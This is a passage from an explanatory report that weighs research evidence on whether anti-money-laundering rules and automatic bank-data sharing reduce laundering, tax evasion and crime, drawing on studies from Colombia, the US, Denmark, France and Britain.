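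After an evaluation, countries detected 31% more laundering cases than the comparison group. A later version of the paper puts the figure at 37%, according to a summary on Fracassi and colleagues' website. But the researchers found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud in the four years after an evaluation.

The rise in detected cases is good evidence that the authorities worked harder or better, but it is little help in estimating how much laundering there was. In a hypothetical country, offenders launder money 1,000 times a year and the authorities detect 50 cases. After an evaluation they detect 66, about a third more. Laundering could equally have fallen to 900 cases, of which the authorities now catch 7.3%, or risen to 1,100, of which they catch 6%.

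Evaluated countries also traded about 4% less with other countries. According to the later version, the fall was mainly in goods that launderers can use to move money, for instance by falsifying prices. Some of the lost trade may have been laundering, in which case the money may have taken another route. But honest dealers in the same goods face the same checks and delays.

### Bank deposits in Colombia

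The best evidence that stricter rules can drive criminal money out of banks comes from Colombia, the world's largest cocaine producer. In 2008 its government required banks to set up systems to identify and manage the risk of laundering. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026) found in *Drug money and bank lending* that deposits then fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking.

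Nobody can observe drug money directly, so Slutzky and colleagues measured each municipality's exposure to trafficking by the amount of cocaine authorities had confiscated there before the rule. In an early version of their paper, they estimated that the rule changed deposit growth by 1.2 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure (a typical difference between municipalities), or about an eighth of average growth before the rule.

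The decline became noticeable only after 18 months, around the time prosecutors began receiving many more laundering cases. This suggests the rule had little effect until banks or their customers expected someone to enforce it. Enforcement had started from almost nothing. In 2005, Colombia's financial intelligence unit received only 36 reports that could start an investigation.

The timing of the lost deposits and their link with earlier cocaine seizures make it likely that a good part was drug money, though some may have belonged to honest customers who disliked the new questions.

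Slutzky and colleagues did not follow that money after it left the banks. Traffickers could have kept it as banknotes, bought land with it or sent it abroad. The researchers used satellite data on night-time lighting to check whether economic activity had moved into the informal sector, and found that it had not. That helps to show that the damage to lawful businesses was real, but not what traffickers did with their cash.

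A drop in bank deposits is also a poor measure of crime because deposits can fall without cocaine production falling. The early version of the paper cites a UN estimate that Colombia could produce 1,379 tonnes of cocaine in 2017, nine years after the rule and 31% more than in 2016. Production depends on many other things, so the rise does not prove that the rule failed to deter anyone.

The rule also hurt people who had nothing to do with drugs. Banks that relied on deposits from trafficking areas cut their lending elsewhere, and small firms that borrowed from those banks lost sales and invested less.

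### American counties after 2012

The United States tightened enforcement in late 2012, when HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over laundering charges and regulators began to fine banks more often. In *The Weight of Compliance*, Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026) compared what happened next in more than 500 counties that the White House had designated as major drug-trafficking areas and in about 2,600 counties without the designation. The data run from 2010 to 2016.

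Deposits in the trafficking counties rose by 2.0% to 2.6% relative to other counties. They should have fallen, as they had in Colombia, if stricter enforcement had pushed drug money out of American banks. Small banks, for which compliance is more expensive relative to their size, withdrew from these counties, and large banks expanded.

Some drug money may still have left, and lawful money may have more than replaced it. The trafficking counties gained about 1% more businesses than the others, and asking prices for homes rose by about 5% more. Large banks may also have taken over the criminal accounts. Ağca and colleagues could not rule out that large banks accepted riskier customers because prosecutors seemed reluctant to charge the banks. Suspicious activity reports increased disproportionately in the trafficking counties, but that does not settle the question because reports can rise for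 several reasons.

The difference from Colombia may have arisen because Colombian banks were facing serious enforcement for the first time, whereas American banks had been reporting large cash transactions since the 1970s. A trafficker who could get past an American bank's checks in 2011 may have found the new ones only a little harder to get past.

Ağca and colleagues also checked the FBI's crime figures and found no noticeable change. Of their eight measures, only burglary showed a statistically significant change, a fall of about 4.5%, and only by a lenient test. With eight measures, chance alone would produce roughly one such result. Robbery rose by an estimated 1.4%, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 7%.

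This is a weak test of deterrence, because the FBI figures cover offences such as murder, robbery and theft, and the study has no measure of drug dealing or fraud. If a drug wholesaler gave up trafficking because no bank would take the money, these figures would change only if violence or theft also fell.

### Payments to countries on a watch list

FATF also puts pressure on whole countries by placing those with serious weaknesses on a public "greylist" while it monitors their progress. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used records from SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international transfers, to study payments after a listing. Greylisted countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change.

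*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, suggests that a listing can make it more expensive to move money, even if no law forbids the transfer, because cross-border payments pass through large international banks that follow their own rules on risk.

The researchers could not tell which payments were criminal, so the fall may include legitimate payments, such as families sending money home and companies paying suppliers. Collin and colleagues found that payments were more likely to fall if they came from other countries with weak AML systems. This could be because launderers had been moving money between two poorly supervised places and then changed their route, or because banks in those countries were especially anxious to avoid attention.

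Effects beyond payments are harder to establish. Collin and colleagues found only limited evidence of any effect on trade. The evidence that a listing deters investors is mixed, according to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020), although many observers believe that it does.

Strict enforcement seems to make international payments more expensive. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) found that laundering risks raise the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. But these are the costs of ordinary payments, and the rules deter criminals only if they raise criminals' costs. Professional launderers may be able to avoid the added costs, and the fees that Chinese brokers charged drug cartels fell over the years when American enforcement became stricter.

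### Where the money goes instead

Researchers who look at only one country's banks can conclude that rules reduced laundering when the money has just moved abroad. Aldama-Navarrete found in *Dark Banking?* that cartel activity in Mexico increased deposits at local banks, which opened more branches in the affected areas even though they had no better lending opportunities there. After Mexicans elected a government that promised law and order, money flowed into US bank branches along the border. Some of that money may have belonged to law-abiding Mexicans who were worried about violence, and the new government's policies went well beyond bank regulation. The study therefore shows how easily money can cross a border, but it doesn't measure how much anti-money-laundering rules alone would move.

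Something similar may have happened in China with cryptocurrency. VoxChina's *Cash in the Darkness* reports research that links cash withdrawals at night with crime, especially crimes that involve cash. The share of withdrawals made at night fell during campaigns against crime but rose after the government banned cryptocurrencies. Some offenders may have gone back to banknotes. A ban goes much further than requiring crypto exchanges to identify their customers, so milder controls might have a smaller or different effect.

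Older evidence is anecdotal. Levi and Reuter mention reports that drug traffickers moved to Britain and the Netherlands after Ireland began pursuing criminal assets, but nobody had counted how many stayed. The laundering networks that Gerbrands and colleagues studied seem to have changed their methods after the EU announced stricter rules.

The American study offers some evidence that drug money did not move from banks into bars, restaurants and convenience stores. If it had, such businesses should have grown in the trafficking counties, but Ağca and colleagues found that the number of cash-intensive businesses there fell by about 3% relative to other industries.

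Property is harder to rule out. Until 2016, American title companies, which handle home sales, did not have to find out who was behind a company buying a house with cash, so drug money could account for some of the rise in house prices. The researchers think better access to credit is the likelier explanation, because prices rose most in poorer neighbourhoods, but they could not separate lawful purchases from criminal ones. Street-level proceeds might well go into cheap houses near where the buyer lives, as they often did in the Dutch police files.

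### What it means to find no effect on crime

Levi and Reuter concluded in 2006 that the available data "weakly suggest" that AML rules had not had major effects in suppressing crime. They could not cite a single published study that had tested the question. Their judgement rested partly on theory and partly on a rough calculation of how risky laundering was in the United States:

1. American courts convicted about 2,000 people of laundering each year.
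2. If criminals laundered $300 billion a year and the average launderer handled $10 million, there were 30,000 launderers.
3. A launderer's chance of conviction was then 2,000 out of 30,000, or 6.7% a year.

For comparison, someone selling cocaine in the late 1980s had a 25% to 30% chance of going to prison. Levi and Reuter thought even 6.7% overstated the risk to launderers, since many of those convicted were probably the launderers' customers, and most launderers seemed to handle less than $10 million. But the 6.7% depends heavily on the $300 billion figure, one of the doubtful estimates discussed earlier. If the true figure were $100 billion, the same method would give a risk of 20%.

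The newer studies have not overturned the 2006 judgement. But missing or poor data are not evidence of no effect, as Fracassi and colleagues note about their own results. Crime statistics are noisy, and four years may be too short for new laws to change what criminals do. Stricter rules may also deter some frauds while bringing others to light, so the number of recorded frauds hardly changes.

The rules could have a real effect on crime that is too small to detect, as drug prices show. Levi and Reuter calculate that even a 50% increase in laundering fees would raise drug prices by only 1.25%. Yet the White House drug policy office published two estimates of the retail price of cocaine in the United States in 1998, $190 and $132. If a 1.25% rise in price reduced drug use by about the same percentage, researchers could not detect the change with data like these.

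Poor statistics could hide a small effect, but if going through a FATF evaluation typically halved fraud or trafficking, they would probably show some sign of it. The results are compatible with a reduction of a few per cent. That could be valuable, although Pol's figures imply that the rules would need to prevent about a tenth of profit-making crime to justify their cost.

American banks had AML duties long before 2012, and most countries already had some rules when FATF evaluated them. These studies therefore measure the effect of a country making its rules stricter or enforcing them better. We can't use them to estimate how much crime there would be if banks everywhere stopped checking for criminal money.

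### Which outcome has the best support

| Study | Less dirty money in regulated banks? | Less laundering in total? | Less crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferwerda, 17 countries | Not tested | Not tested | Linked only to international cooperation, and probably not caused by it |
| Fracassi and colleagues, FATF evaluations | Not tested | Unclear: authorities detected more cases | No measurable change |
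| Slutzky and colleagues, Colombia | Probably yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ağca and colleagues, United States | Unclear: total deposits rose | Not tested | No clear change in the offences covered |
| Collin and colleagues, greylisted countries | Unclear: fewer payments of all kinds | Not tested | Not tested |

Strict enforcement can push criminal money out of banks, at least where the banks had previously asked few questions about the money. This outcome has the best support, although the evidence comes largely from Colombia. Nobody has shown convincingly that total laundering falls as a result, and the better studies of crime have found no clear effect.

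To settle the other two questions, researchers would have to track the money and the crime together. A government extending AML duties to a new industry could introduce them region by region, in random order. Researchers could then compare regions that had the duties with regions still waiting for them. They would need to track cash, property and cryptocurrency as well as bank deposits, and to include neighbouring regions, where displaced money would probably go.

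Researchers would also need a measure of crime that does not depend on how hard the police are looking. Fraud is probably the best candidate, because people can report their losses in surveys whether or not they told the police, and fraudsters often need a bank account to receive the money. Drug use would be a poor choice if the expected change is only about 1%.

Online fraud would complicate such a study because a fraudster in one region can steal from victims in another. The researchers would have to record where the stolen money arrived as well as where the victims lived. If less of it reached accounts in the regulated regions but victims across the country lost as much as before, the fraudsters would only have switched to banks elsewhere.

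## What happened to hidden wealth when tax authorities began sharing bank data

Researchers who saw deposits fall in Colombia could not tell where the money went. Offshore tax evasion is easier to follow. Banks in the main financial centres report how much foreigners from each country have deposited with them, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, collects the figures. The dates when governments began sharing bank account information are also known. If French deposits in Switzerland fall after the two countries sign a treaty, researchers can check whether French deposits in the Cayman Islands rise.

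It is legal to keep money abroad, but the owner normally has to declare the income from it at home. Before the reforms, taxpayers failed to report more than 90% of offshore financial wealth, according to Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*. Someone who has a hidden account in haven A, and expects the tax authority to learn of it, can respond in four ways:

| Response | Deposits in haven A | Deposits in all havens | Hidden wealth |
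|---|---|---|---|
| Repatriation: bring the money home, where banks report it | Fall | Fall | Falls |
| Relocation: move it to another haven | Fall | No change | No change |
| Conversion: buy something the rules don't cover, such as a house | Fall | Fall | No change |
| Compliance without moving: leave it there and declare it | No change | No change | Falls |

Deposits in haven A fall in three of the four cases, but hidden wealth falls in only one of those three. Deposit figures alone therefore can't show how much evasion has declined.

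### From requests to automatic reports

In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened sanctions against any tax haven that had not signed at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Under these treaties a tax authority could request information about a particular taxpayer only if it already had well-documented grounds for suspicion. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) show in *The End of Bank Secrecy* that such requests were rare. The United States made 894 requests under all its tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

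The United States passed a much stronger law in 2010, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). It requires foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts every year, whether or not anyone suspects those customers of wrongdoing. A bank that refuses can lose 30% of its income from American sources to a withholding tax. The first reports arrived in 2015.

Other governments then built a similar system among themselves. The G20 endorsed automatic exchange in September 2013, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014. Banks give their own country's tax authority the account balances and income of customers who live abroad, and the authority passes the data to those customers' home countries. If a shell company owns the account, the bank is supposed to identify the people behind it. The first countries exchanged data in 2017,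 Switzerland and most others followed in 2018, and more than 100 now take part. The United States has not joined, and it sends other countries less information under FATCA than it receives.

### Treaties that moved money between havens

Soon after France and Switzerland agreed to share information on request, someone secretly recorded one of France's richest people talking to her wealth manager about two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France. The money went back to France only after the recordings became public.

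Johannesen and Zucman tested whether other evaders did what the wealth manager proposed. They used unpublished BIS data on deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011 to compare pairs of countries that had signed a treaty with pairs that had not. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Some of these deposits belong to companies that aren't evading tax, so if tax evaders own half, their deposits fell by about 22%. The treaties did not affect deposits that banks hold with other banks, which play no part in personal tax evasion. This makes it more likely that the treaties caused the fall.

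Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Each time a country signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with that country. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard, and its deposits fell by 15%. Cyprus signed two, and its deposits rose by 60%.

Swiss records show little sign that evaders declared their accounts and left the money where it was. EU residents could avoid a Swiss withholding tax on their interest by declaring it at home, but most did not. The share they declared rose no faster in countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland than in countries that had not. The main response that Johannesen and Zucman could detect was therefore to move the money. Most of the hidden money probably did not move, since tax authorities were so unlikely to request information about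 any one account.

### Deposits under automatic exchange

*Hidden Treasures*, an IMF study (Beer, Coelho and Leduc 2019), compared the old and new systems using BIS data from 39 countries between 1995 and 2018. Treaties to share data on request again seemed to reduce haven deposits by roughly a tenth, but over this longer period the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Automatic exchange reduced them by about 25%, with a margin of error from 13% to 37%. That estimate depends on the method, and was 46% before the study allowed each banking country's deposits to follow their own long-term trend.

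Two other studies give estimates on either side of this one. *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) estimated a fall of 11.5%. Beer and colleagues object that this estimate relies on a list of only five havens, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant with a longer list. *The Big Bang*, which studied FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard together, estimated that household assets in havens were 67% lower than they would have been without automatic exchange. That estimate excludes assets held through companies.

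These estimates differ partly because they cover different money. The 25% fall is for all deposits except those of banks, including deposits of companies that had no reason to react. If evaders own half of the total, as Johannesen and Zucman assumed, their deposits fell by about 50%, which is much closer to 67%.

Some of the missing money may have gone to the United States. Casi and colleagues found that the country had become an attractive place for deposits after other countries adopted the standard. Beer and colleagues found that deposits from havens into American banks rose by more than 20% after the havens signed FATCA agreements, though the evidence is statistically weak. A European who owns a company in a haven can put its money in an American bank, which will not report the European's name back.

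### Where Danish money went

Individual tax records can separate the four responses much better than national totals. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (2026), Boas, Johannesen and colleagues matched foreign banks' reports on Danish taxpayers, about 650,000 a year, with data on the taxpayers' tax returns, wealth and international transfers.

To measure repatriation, the study looked at transfers from tax havens to Denmark. Some came from the recipients' own accounts and some from other people's accounts, for example as wages. The two kinds grew in parallel from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 announced automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts grew much faster, and by 2019 the extra amount had reached 13.2 billion kroner (about $2 billion). The recipients' reported wealth in Denmark rose by the same sum, but their reported foreign wealth did not fall, so they had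 evidently been hiding the money. More than half of the effect came from the richest 0.1% of taxpayers.

Boas and colleagues estimate that Danes would have been hiding 30.1 billion kroner in foreign accounts in their own names if automatic exchange had never begun:

| What happened to the money | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners left it abroad and began declaring it | 6.0 | 20% |
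| Owners still hid it, but an audit could now find it | 3.6 | 12% |
| It remained hidden | 7.3 | 24% |

Audits corrected only some of the cases they could have found. Adjusting for this gives an estimate that the reform eliminated 67% of the evasion, with a plausible range of 56% to 95%.

The calculation could miss hidden money that Danes converted into other assets. It adds the money they still held in foreign accounts to the money they brought home, so it omits, for example, a hidden Swiss portfolio that the owner sold to buy a villa in Spain. If Danes had converted another 5 billion kroner in this way, the reduction would be about 57% instead of 67%. A much larger omission looks unlikely, because a separate estimate based on 2007 data puts the hidden total at 27.2 billion kroner, slightly below this calculation's 30.1 billion.

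The Danish study also offers some evidence on people who hide behind companies. Between 2012 and 2019, transfers to Danes from haven accounts registered to owners in other havens, who are mostly shell companies, rose by about 500% relative to ordinary payments from havens. Many users of shell companies evidently responded to the new rules, although nobody knows how much they had hidden. However, Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz concluded, in research summarised in Economic Policy's *Tackling tax evasion*, that automatic exchange had worked on less sophisticated investors but might work less well on people who use trusts and shell companies.

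### Whether Denmark is typical

The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre, produced the figure that campaigners and officials often repeat, that offshore tax evasion has fallen by a factor of three in a decade. Parrinello, who works there, explains that it comes from the Danish data. Denmark is a rich country with a capable tax authority, and applying its figure to the world assumes that evasion fell as much elsewhere. Havens report about 40% less wealth than researchers think they hold. Parrinello also cites a study in which repatriation rose by up to 73% where havens enforced the standard strictly and did not rise where they enforced it weakly.

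The total amount of offshore wealth has not fallen since the reform, which fits the French evidence that many people kept their accounts and began to declare them. *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital* (Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 150,000 French taxpayers declared a foreign account before 2013, and almost 400,000 did a year after the first exchange. The rise in declared foreign income came entirely from people who had not previously reported an account.

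From 2013 to 2017, France offered lower penalties, and in practice no prosecution, to people who disclosed their hidden accounts before investigators found them. About 45,000 households disclosed €32 billion, about 90% of it in Switzerland. They were under pressure from automatic exchange and also from French courts, which were convicting people whose names had appeared in leaked records from HSBC's Geneva bank. But a similar offer in 2009, when bank secrecy was still strong, had brought back only about €7 billion.

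Poorer countries may benefit less. *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, describes taxpayers who kept evading tax because the authorities seldom compared their returns with the banks' reports. But Boas and colleagues cite new studies from South Africa and Colombia that found large improvements.

### Houses, crypto and other gaps

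The Common Reporting Standard covers bank accounts and securities but not property. In *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth* (2022), Bomare and Le Guern Herry used British records of homes and other buildings bought by foreign companies. Purchases rose after the standard was introduced, and the increase came from companies registered in the havens most exposed to the standard. In a later version, *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (2025), they conclude that owners were replacing financial assets with property.

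Parrinello estimates that about $45 billion went into British property, or 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016. That implies total withdrawals of around $500 billion. Some of the rest may have gone into property in other countries, but nobody has added up those purchases.

Owners can also stay with the same bank and use a gap in the reporting duty. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. The bank did not have to report the accounts that held 81% of the wealth of residents of participating countries. That duty fell instead on investment funds, trust companies and similar firms, and customers sometimes controlled the firm that was supposed to report on them. They also found that customers at greater risk of exposure closed their accounts in advance.

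Governments are now trying to close the two best-known gaps, crypto-assets and property. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to exchanging data on crypto-assets, and a smaller group had made a similar commitment for property. Crypto exchanges and wallet providers will have to report their users' identities, holdings and trades. It is too early to measure the effect. If crypto follows the pattern of bank deposits, the effect will depend largely on how many countries stay out and how easily owners can hold coins without using a firm that has to report them.

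### A choice that drug traffickers do not have

Treaties that covered only some countries mostly moved hidden money to places they did not reach. Automatic sharing of bank data among many countries reduced evasion substantially and moved some of the remaining hidden money elsewhere. This is a reason to expect anti-money-laundering rules to work better when many countries enforce similar duties than when one country enforces strict duties alone.

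Sharing bank data with tax authorities also depends on anti-money-laundering rules. Banks could report on foreign customers fairly cheaply because they already held much of the information from know-your-customer checks. In Denmark, the extra tax was at least 7.7 times what the system cost the banks and the tax authority. Interception rates don't include this benefit. By contrast, Pol puts the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules at a hundred times the amount recovered.

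But most of the Danish improvement came from people who chose to comply, and many could do so because they had earned the money lawfully. A surgeon who hid fees in Switzerland can declare the account, pay the tax and a penalty, and keep the rest. The French households that came forward paid €7.8 billion on €32 billion of assets, or about 24%. A cocaine importer who declared a Swiss account would have to explain where the money came from, and could lose all of it and go to prison.

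A drug importer can still safely relocate or convert money, but cannot realistically repatriate or voluntarily declare it, the two responses that accounted for 64% of the hidden Danish money. The same reporting system would therefore probably move a larger share of drug money than of untaxed fees, and reveal much less of it to the authorities.

Bank reports could still help investigators find an importer's account, as they helped Danish auditors find undeclared accounts. But countries generally agree to use the exchanged data only for tax purposes, so a tax office may have a record of the account that the police cannot freely use.

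## Whether cases start with police work or with bank reports

Police have freer access to suspicious activity reports, which banks file for investigators to use. If those reports lead police to money they would never have found otherwise, the seizure should be credited to anti-money-laundering rules. The rules may have added little if police were already investigating the offender, even though the money was in a bank.

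### Cases that begin with the crime

Most confiscation cases in Britain seem to start with ordinary police work. Drug offences accounted for 2,388 of the 3,490 confiscation orders in 2025/26, according to the Home Office, and the average drugs order was for less than £38,000. In a typical drugs case, officers catch someone dealing, and a financial investigator then works out what the dealer earned and owns.

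Convictions for laundering fit the same pattern. The Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025) counts 3,756 in England and Wales in 2024, but laundering was the principal offence, meaning the one with the heaviest sentence, in only 1,036. In many of the others, the offender got a longer sentence for another crime, such as supplying drugs. This is only indirect evidence of how the cases began, because a bank's report could have led police to a dealer who then got his heaviest sentence for dealing.

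The National Crime Agency's *National Economic Crime Centre Annual Report 2024-2025* describes a larger example of police work, Operation Destabilise. The agency's investigators identified two Russian-speaking networks, Smart and TGR, that laundered money for drug traffickers, firearms suppliers and ransomware groups. The networks collected cash from criminals in Britain and gave them cryptocurrency in return, so neither side of the exchange had to go through a bank. The operation had led to 129 arrests and the seizure of more than £25 million by the time of the *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*.

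The NCA also sent banks and other firms an alert describing the warning signs it had found. If a bank uses the alert to spot a suspicious customer and files a report, the case will appear to have started with the bank, even though the police told the bank what to look for.

### Cases that begin with the money

The £53.9 million from suspended Barclays accounts reached the state by the opposite route. The bank had already set the money aside, so the NCA had to establish a right to it but not find it. The 61,000 bitcoin case also began with the money, when Jian Wen tried to buy houses in London and was asked how she could pay for them. AML rules require lawyers and estate agents to ask such questions.

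A few cases like these can greatly change the share of recoveries that came from AML checks. The Barclays money alone made up about 16% of British recoveries in 2022/23. If Britain kept all the bitcoin, more than 90% of that year's recoveries would come from a case that began with an AML check.

Even when a bank reports first, its monitoring may not have found the crime. Fraud victims often notice that their money has gone and tell their bank, which may then report the account that received it. Banks also have their own reasons to stop fraud, since they may have to refund the victim. In 2025/26, agencies seized or froze £376.4 million under forfeiture powers. They recorded £84.7 million of this as fraud, nearly all of it in accounts. Some of the fraud money would probably have been discovered without any reporting duty.

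### When a bank asks for consent

The most detailed British evidence comes from firms' requests to the NCA for a defence against money laundering before they go ahead with a suspicious transaction. The NCA has seven working days to decide, and took 2.8 days on average in 2024/25, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). If it refuses, a court can extend how long the firm must hold the money, giving investigators more time to gather evidence for a freezing order.

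Authorities denied suspected criminals £382.6 million after such requests in 2024/25, the most in any year and 59% more than in 2023/24, according to the IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). One request accounted for more than £103 million of this (The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*). Without it, the rise would have been about 16%.

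"Denied" mostly means frozen, so some of this money will go back to its owners. Gherson's *The Economic Crime Levy Report 2024–25* mentions one civil case in which a consent request led to the recovery of £17.5 million. That is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's figures for 2024/25, which show £7.5 million from civil recovery orders and £13.9 million from account forfeitures of £1 million or more. Perhaps the £17.5 million is what a court awarded, and the state collected it later.

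The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* for 2023/24 comes closest to showing how much money the police would otherwise have missed. It separately counts requests where the NCA knew of no previous or existing investigation. The NCA at first refused 1,804 of these, and in 976 cases investigators then restrained, froze or forfeited a total of £121.1 million. They did the same with another £32.2 million in cases where the NCA had granted the request. The two sums make up 64% of the £240.1 million denied that year. The rest came from cases that the police were already investigating or had investigated before.

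The 64% may overstate how much banks discovered, because a local police force can suspect someone without opening an investigation that the NCA knows about. But it is still strong evidence that banks don't only tell the police what the police already know.

Most account freezes now seem to result from consent requests. In 2024/25 these requests led to 2,048 freezing orders, restraint orders and forfeitures, while agencies obtained 2,221 account freezing orders from all sources. The two counts aren't directly comparable because the first includes restraint orders and forfeitures, but the NCA says investigators have increasingly used account freezing orders to act on consent requests. Account freezing orders made up 74% of the value that agencies seized or froze under forfeiture powers in 2025/26, up from 70% a year earlier.

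The requests have had much less effect outside bank accounts. Refusals led to only five of the 3,830 cash seizures that agencies made in 2022/23, and to none in 2023/24. The requests may also seldom involve cryptocurrency. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* show that crypto exchanges filed more than 14,000 suspicious activity reports in 2024/25 but made only 107 consent requests.

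### How officials decide that a report helped

Consent requests are a small minority of all reports. To measure the contribution of the rest, Home Office analysts used a national database in which investigators record the assets they freeze and recover. Investigators tick a box in it if a report of any kind "assisted" the case. In 2022/23 they had ticked it for 36% of the value frozen but only 18% of the value of the confiscation and forfeiture orders that courts made.

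The table compares the measures for that year. The Home Office percentages imply that agencies froze about £640 million in total.

| What counts as a contribution, 2022/23 | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NCA refused a consent request and knew of no investigation | £121.3m frozen | 19% |
| Investigator ticked the box for any kind of report | £230.4m frozen | 36% |
| Authorities acted after a consent request, whether or not police were already investigating | £272.6m frozen | 43% |
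| Investigator ticked the box for any kind of report | £51.6m in court orders | 18% |

(The third share is approximate, because the NCA's figure includes actions under powers that the Home Office analysis left out.)

Investigators probably leave the box unticked in many cases where a bank report helped. The NCA disguises the source of its intelligence before passing it on, so investigators may not know that it came from a bank. Some forget about a report by the time they obtain an order, and others aren't sure how much a report must help to justify ticking the box. The Home Office therefore treats both of its percentages as minimums.

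These figures are minimums only for how often a report helped in some way. An investigator could tick the box whether a report revealed a hidden account or merely confirmed an address, so the share of cases that would have failed without the report could be well below 36%.

Several things could explain why the share halves between freezing and the final order. Investigators have more time to forget the report, and authorities seem to lose a larger part of the money they freeze in accounts than of the cash they seize. Confiscation orders also include many drug cases in which a bank may have reported nothing. The analysts could link reports to only 73 convictions that led to a confiscation order in 2022/23, while courts were making roughly 3,000 confiscation and civil recovery orders a year.

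### What bank information adds to existing cases

Reports can help the police even when they don't start a case. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025) describes investigators using them both to open cases and to add to existing ones, since they contain details such as phone numbers and addresses. An officer who already suspects a dealer may learn from a report that the dealer also controls a company account.

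A recent experiment suggests that this second use is more common. The National Crime Agency (NCA) and seven British banks pooled data on higher-risk customers, and a joint team searched it for signs of organised crime. In 2024/25 the team produced 338 intelligence reports on particular targets, but the NCA counted only six new investigations. The project also identified suspects and assets that investigators had not known about.

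The NCA's wider network of partnerships with private firms contributed "directly, or indirectly" to finding more than £66 million that authorities then restrained, seized or tried to recover in court. That was about 8% of the £844.4 million that authorities across the country froze or seized that year. Because the £66 million includes indirect contributions, it could include money from many cases that would have succeeded without the partnerships.

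Levi and Reuter reached a similar view in 2006. They thought the rules helped catch some people who would otherwise have escaped, but fewer than advocates of following the money had expected. They also thought the rules made it easier to recover money, although the amounts were small compared with criminal income.

None of these measures includes the effect of identity (KYC) checks, and nobody records when those checks help a case. When a detective asks a bank for a suspect's records, the checks make it more likely that the name on the account is real and that the bank knows who owns any company holding the account. Without AML rules, banks would still keep transaction records for their own purposes, but they would have less reason to find out who was behind a shell company.

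### How much of the British rate to credit to the rules

British authorities recovered £345.3 million in 2025/26, or 1.6% of estimated criminal proceeds. The shares from 2022/23 can give a rough idea of how much of this came from reports:

| Basis for the credit | Share of recoveries | Amount | Part of the 1.6% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cases that police probably did not know about | 10% | £35m | 0.2 points |
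| All cases in which a report assisted | 18% | £62m | 0.3 points |
| All account forfeitures, plus 18% of other recoveries | 42% | £144m | 0.7 points |

Refused requests with no known investigation accounted for 53% as much frozen money as cases in which a report assisted. If the same ratio holds for final orders, it reduces the 18% to about 9.5%, shown as 10% in the first row. The last row is a generous estimate because it attributes to reports every pound forfeited from an account, including money that police were already looking for.

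AML rules can therefore fairly be credited with somewhere between a tenth and two-fifths of the money Britain recovers. The range reflects different definitions of what to credit to the rules, not measurement error, and a single case like the bitcoin seizure could push the share far above two-fifths. The true share could also be higher if investigators often forget to tick the box in confiscation cases. Someone who counts the confiscation powers themselves as AML rules could credit the rules with all the money recovered.

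The range applies only to Britain. Banks elsewhere may not have to ask permission before carrying out a suspicious transaction, and police may use the banks' reports differently. The rise in detected laundering cases after FATF evaluations, described earlier, could have come from more police work, better reports or both.

Pol's ratio of a hundred to one compares the cost of compliance with everything that authorities recover, including what police find on their own. Counting only the money that bank reports helped to recover would raise the ratio. If the British shares held worldwide, which is a big assumption, compliance would cost between about 240 and 1,000 times that amount.

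## How much of the money stolen by corrupt rulers is recovered

Corrupt rulers should be easier to catch than drug dealers. They are well known, their official salaries are often public, and they steal too much to keep in banknotes. FATF's standard also requires banks to make extra checks on customers who hold high office abroad and on their families. If financial controls take a large share of any kind of criminal money, the money stolen by corrupt rulers is a likely candidate.

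Most of the figures come from the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative (StAR), which the World Bank and UNODC run together.

### What officials steal and what comes back

In 2004 the campaign group Transparency International estimated that ten notoriously corrupt heads of state had together taken as much as $60 billion out of their countries, according to Reuter (2012) in *Draining Development?*. Officials more often quote StAR's 2007 estimate that public officials steal $20 billion to $40 billion a year from developing and formerly communist countries. Raymond Baker had given the same range for corruption two years earlier, with what Reuter calls "minimal detail" about how he reached his figures. The range covers officials of every rank, so rulers must account for only part of it.

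*Few and Far* (Gray, Hansen and colleagues) surveyed the 34 members of the OECD on how much corruption money from other countries they had frozen and returned. The table adds the results of an earlier survey and multiplies StAR's yearly estimate by the length of each period.

| Period | Estimated theft | Frozen | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2009 | $80bn–$160bn | $1.23bn | $0.28bn |
| 2010 to mid-2012 | $50bn–$100bn | $1.40bn | $0.15bn |
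| Both | $130bn–$260bn | $2.62bn | $0.42bn |

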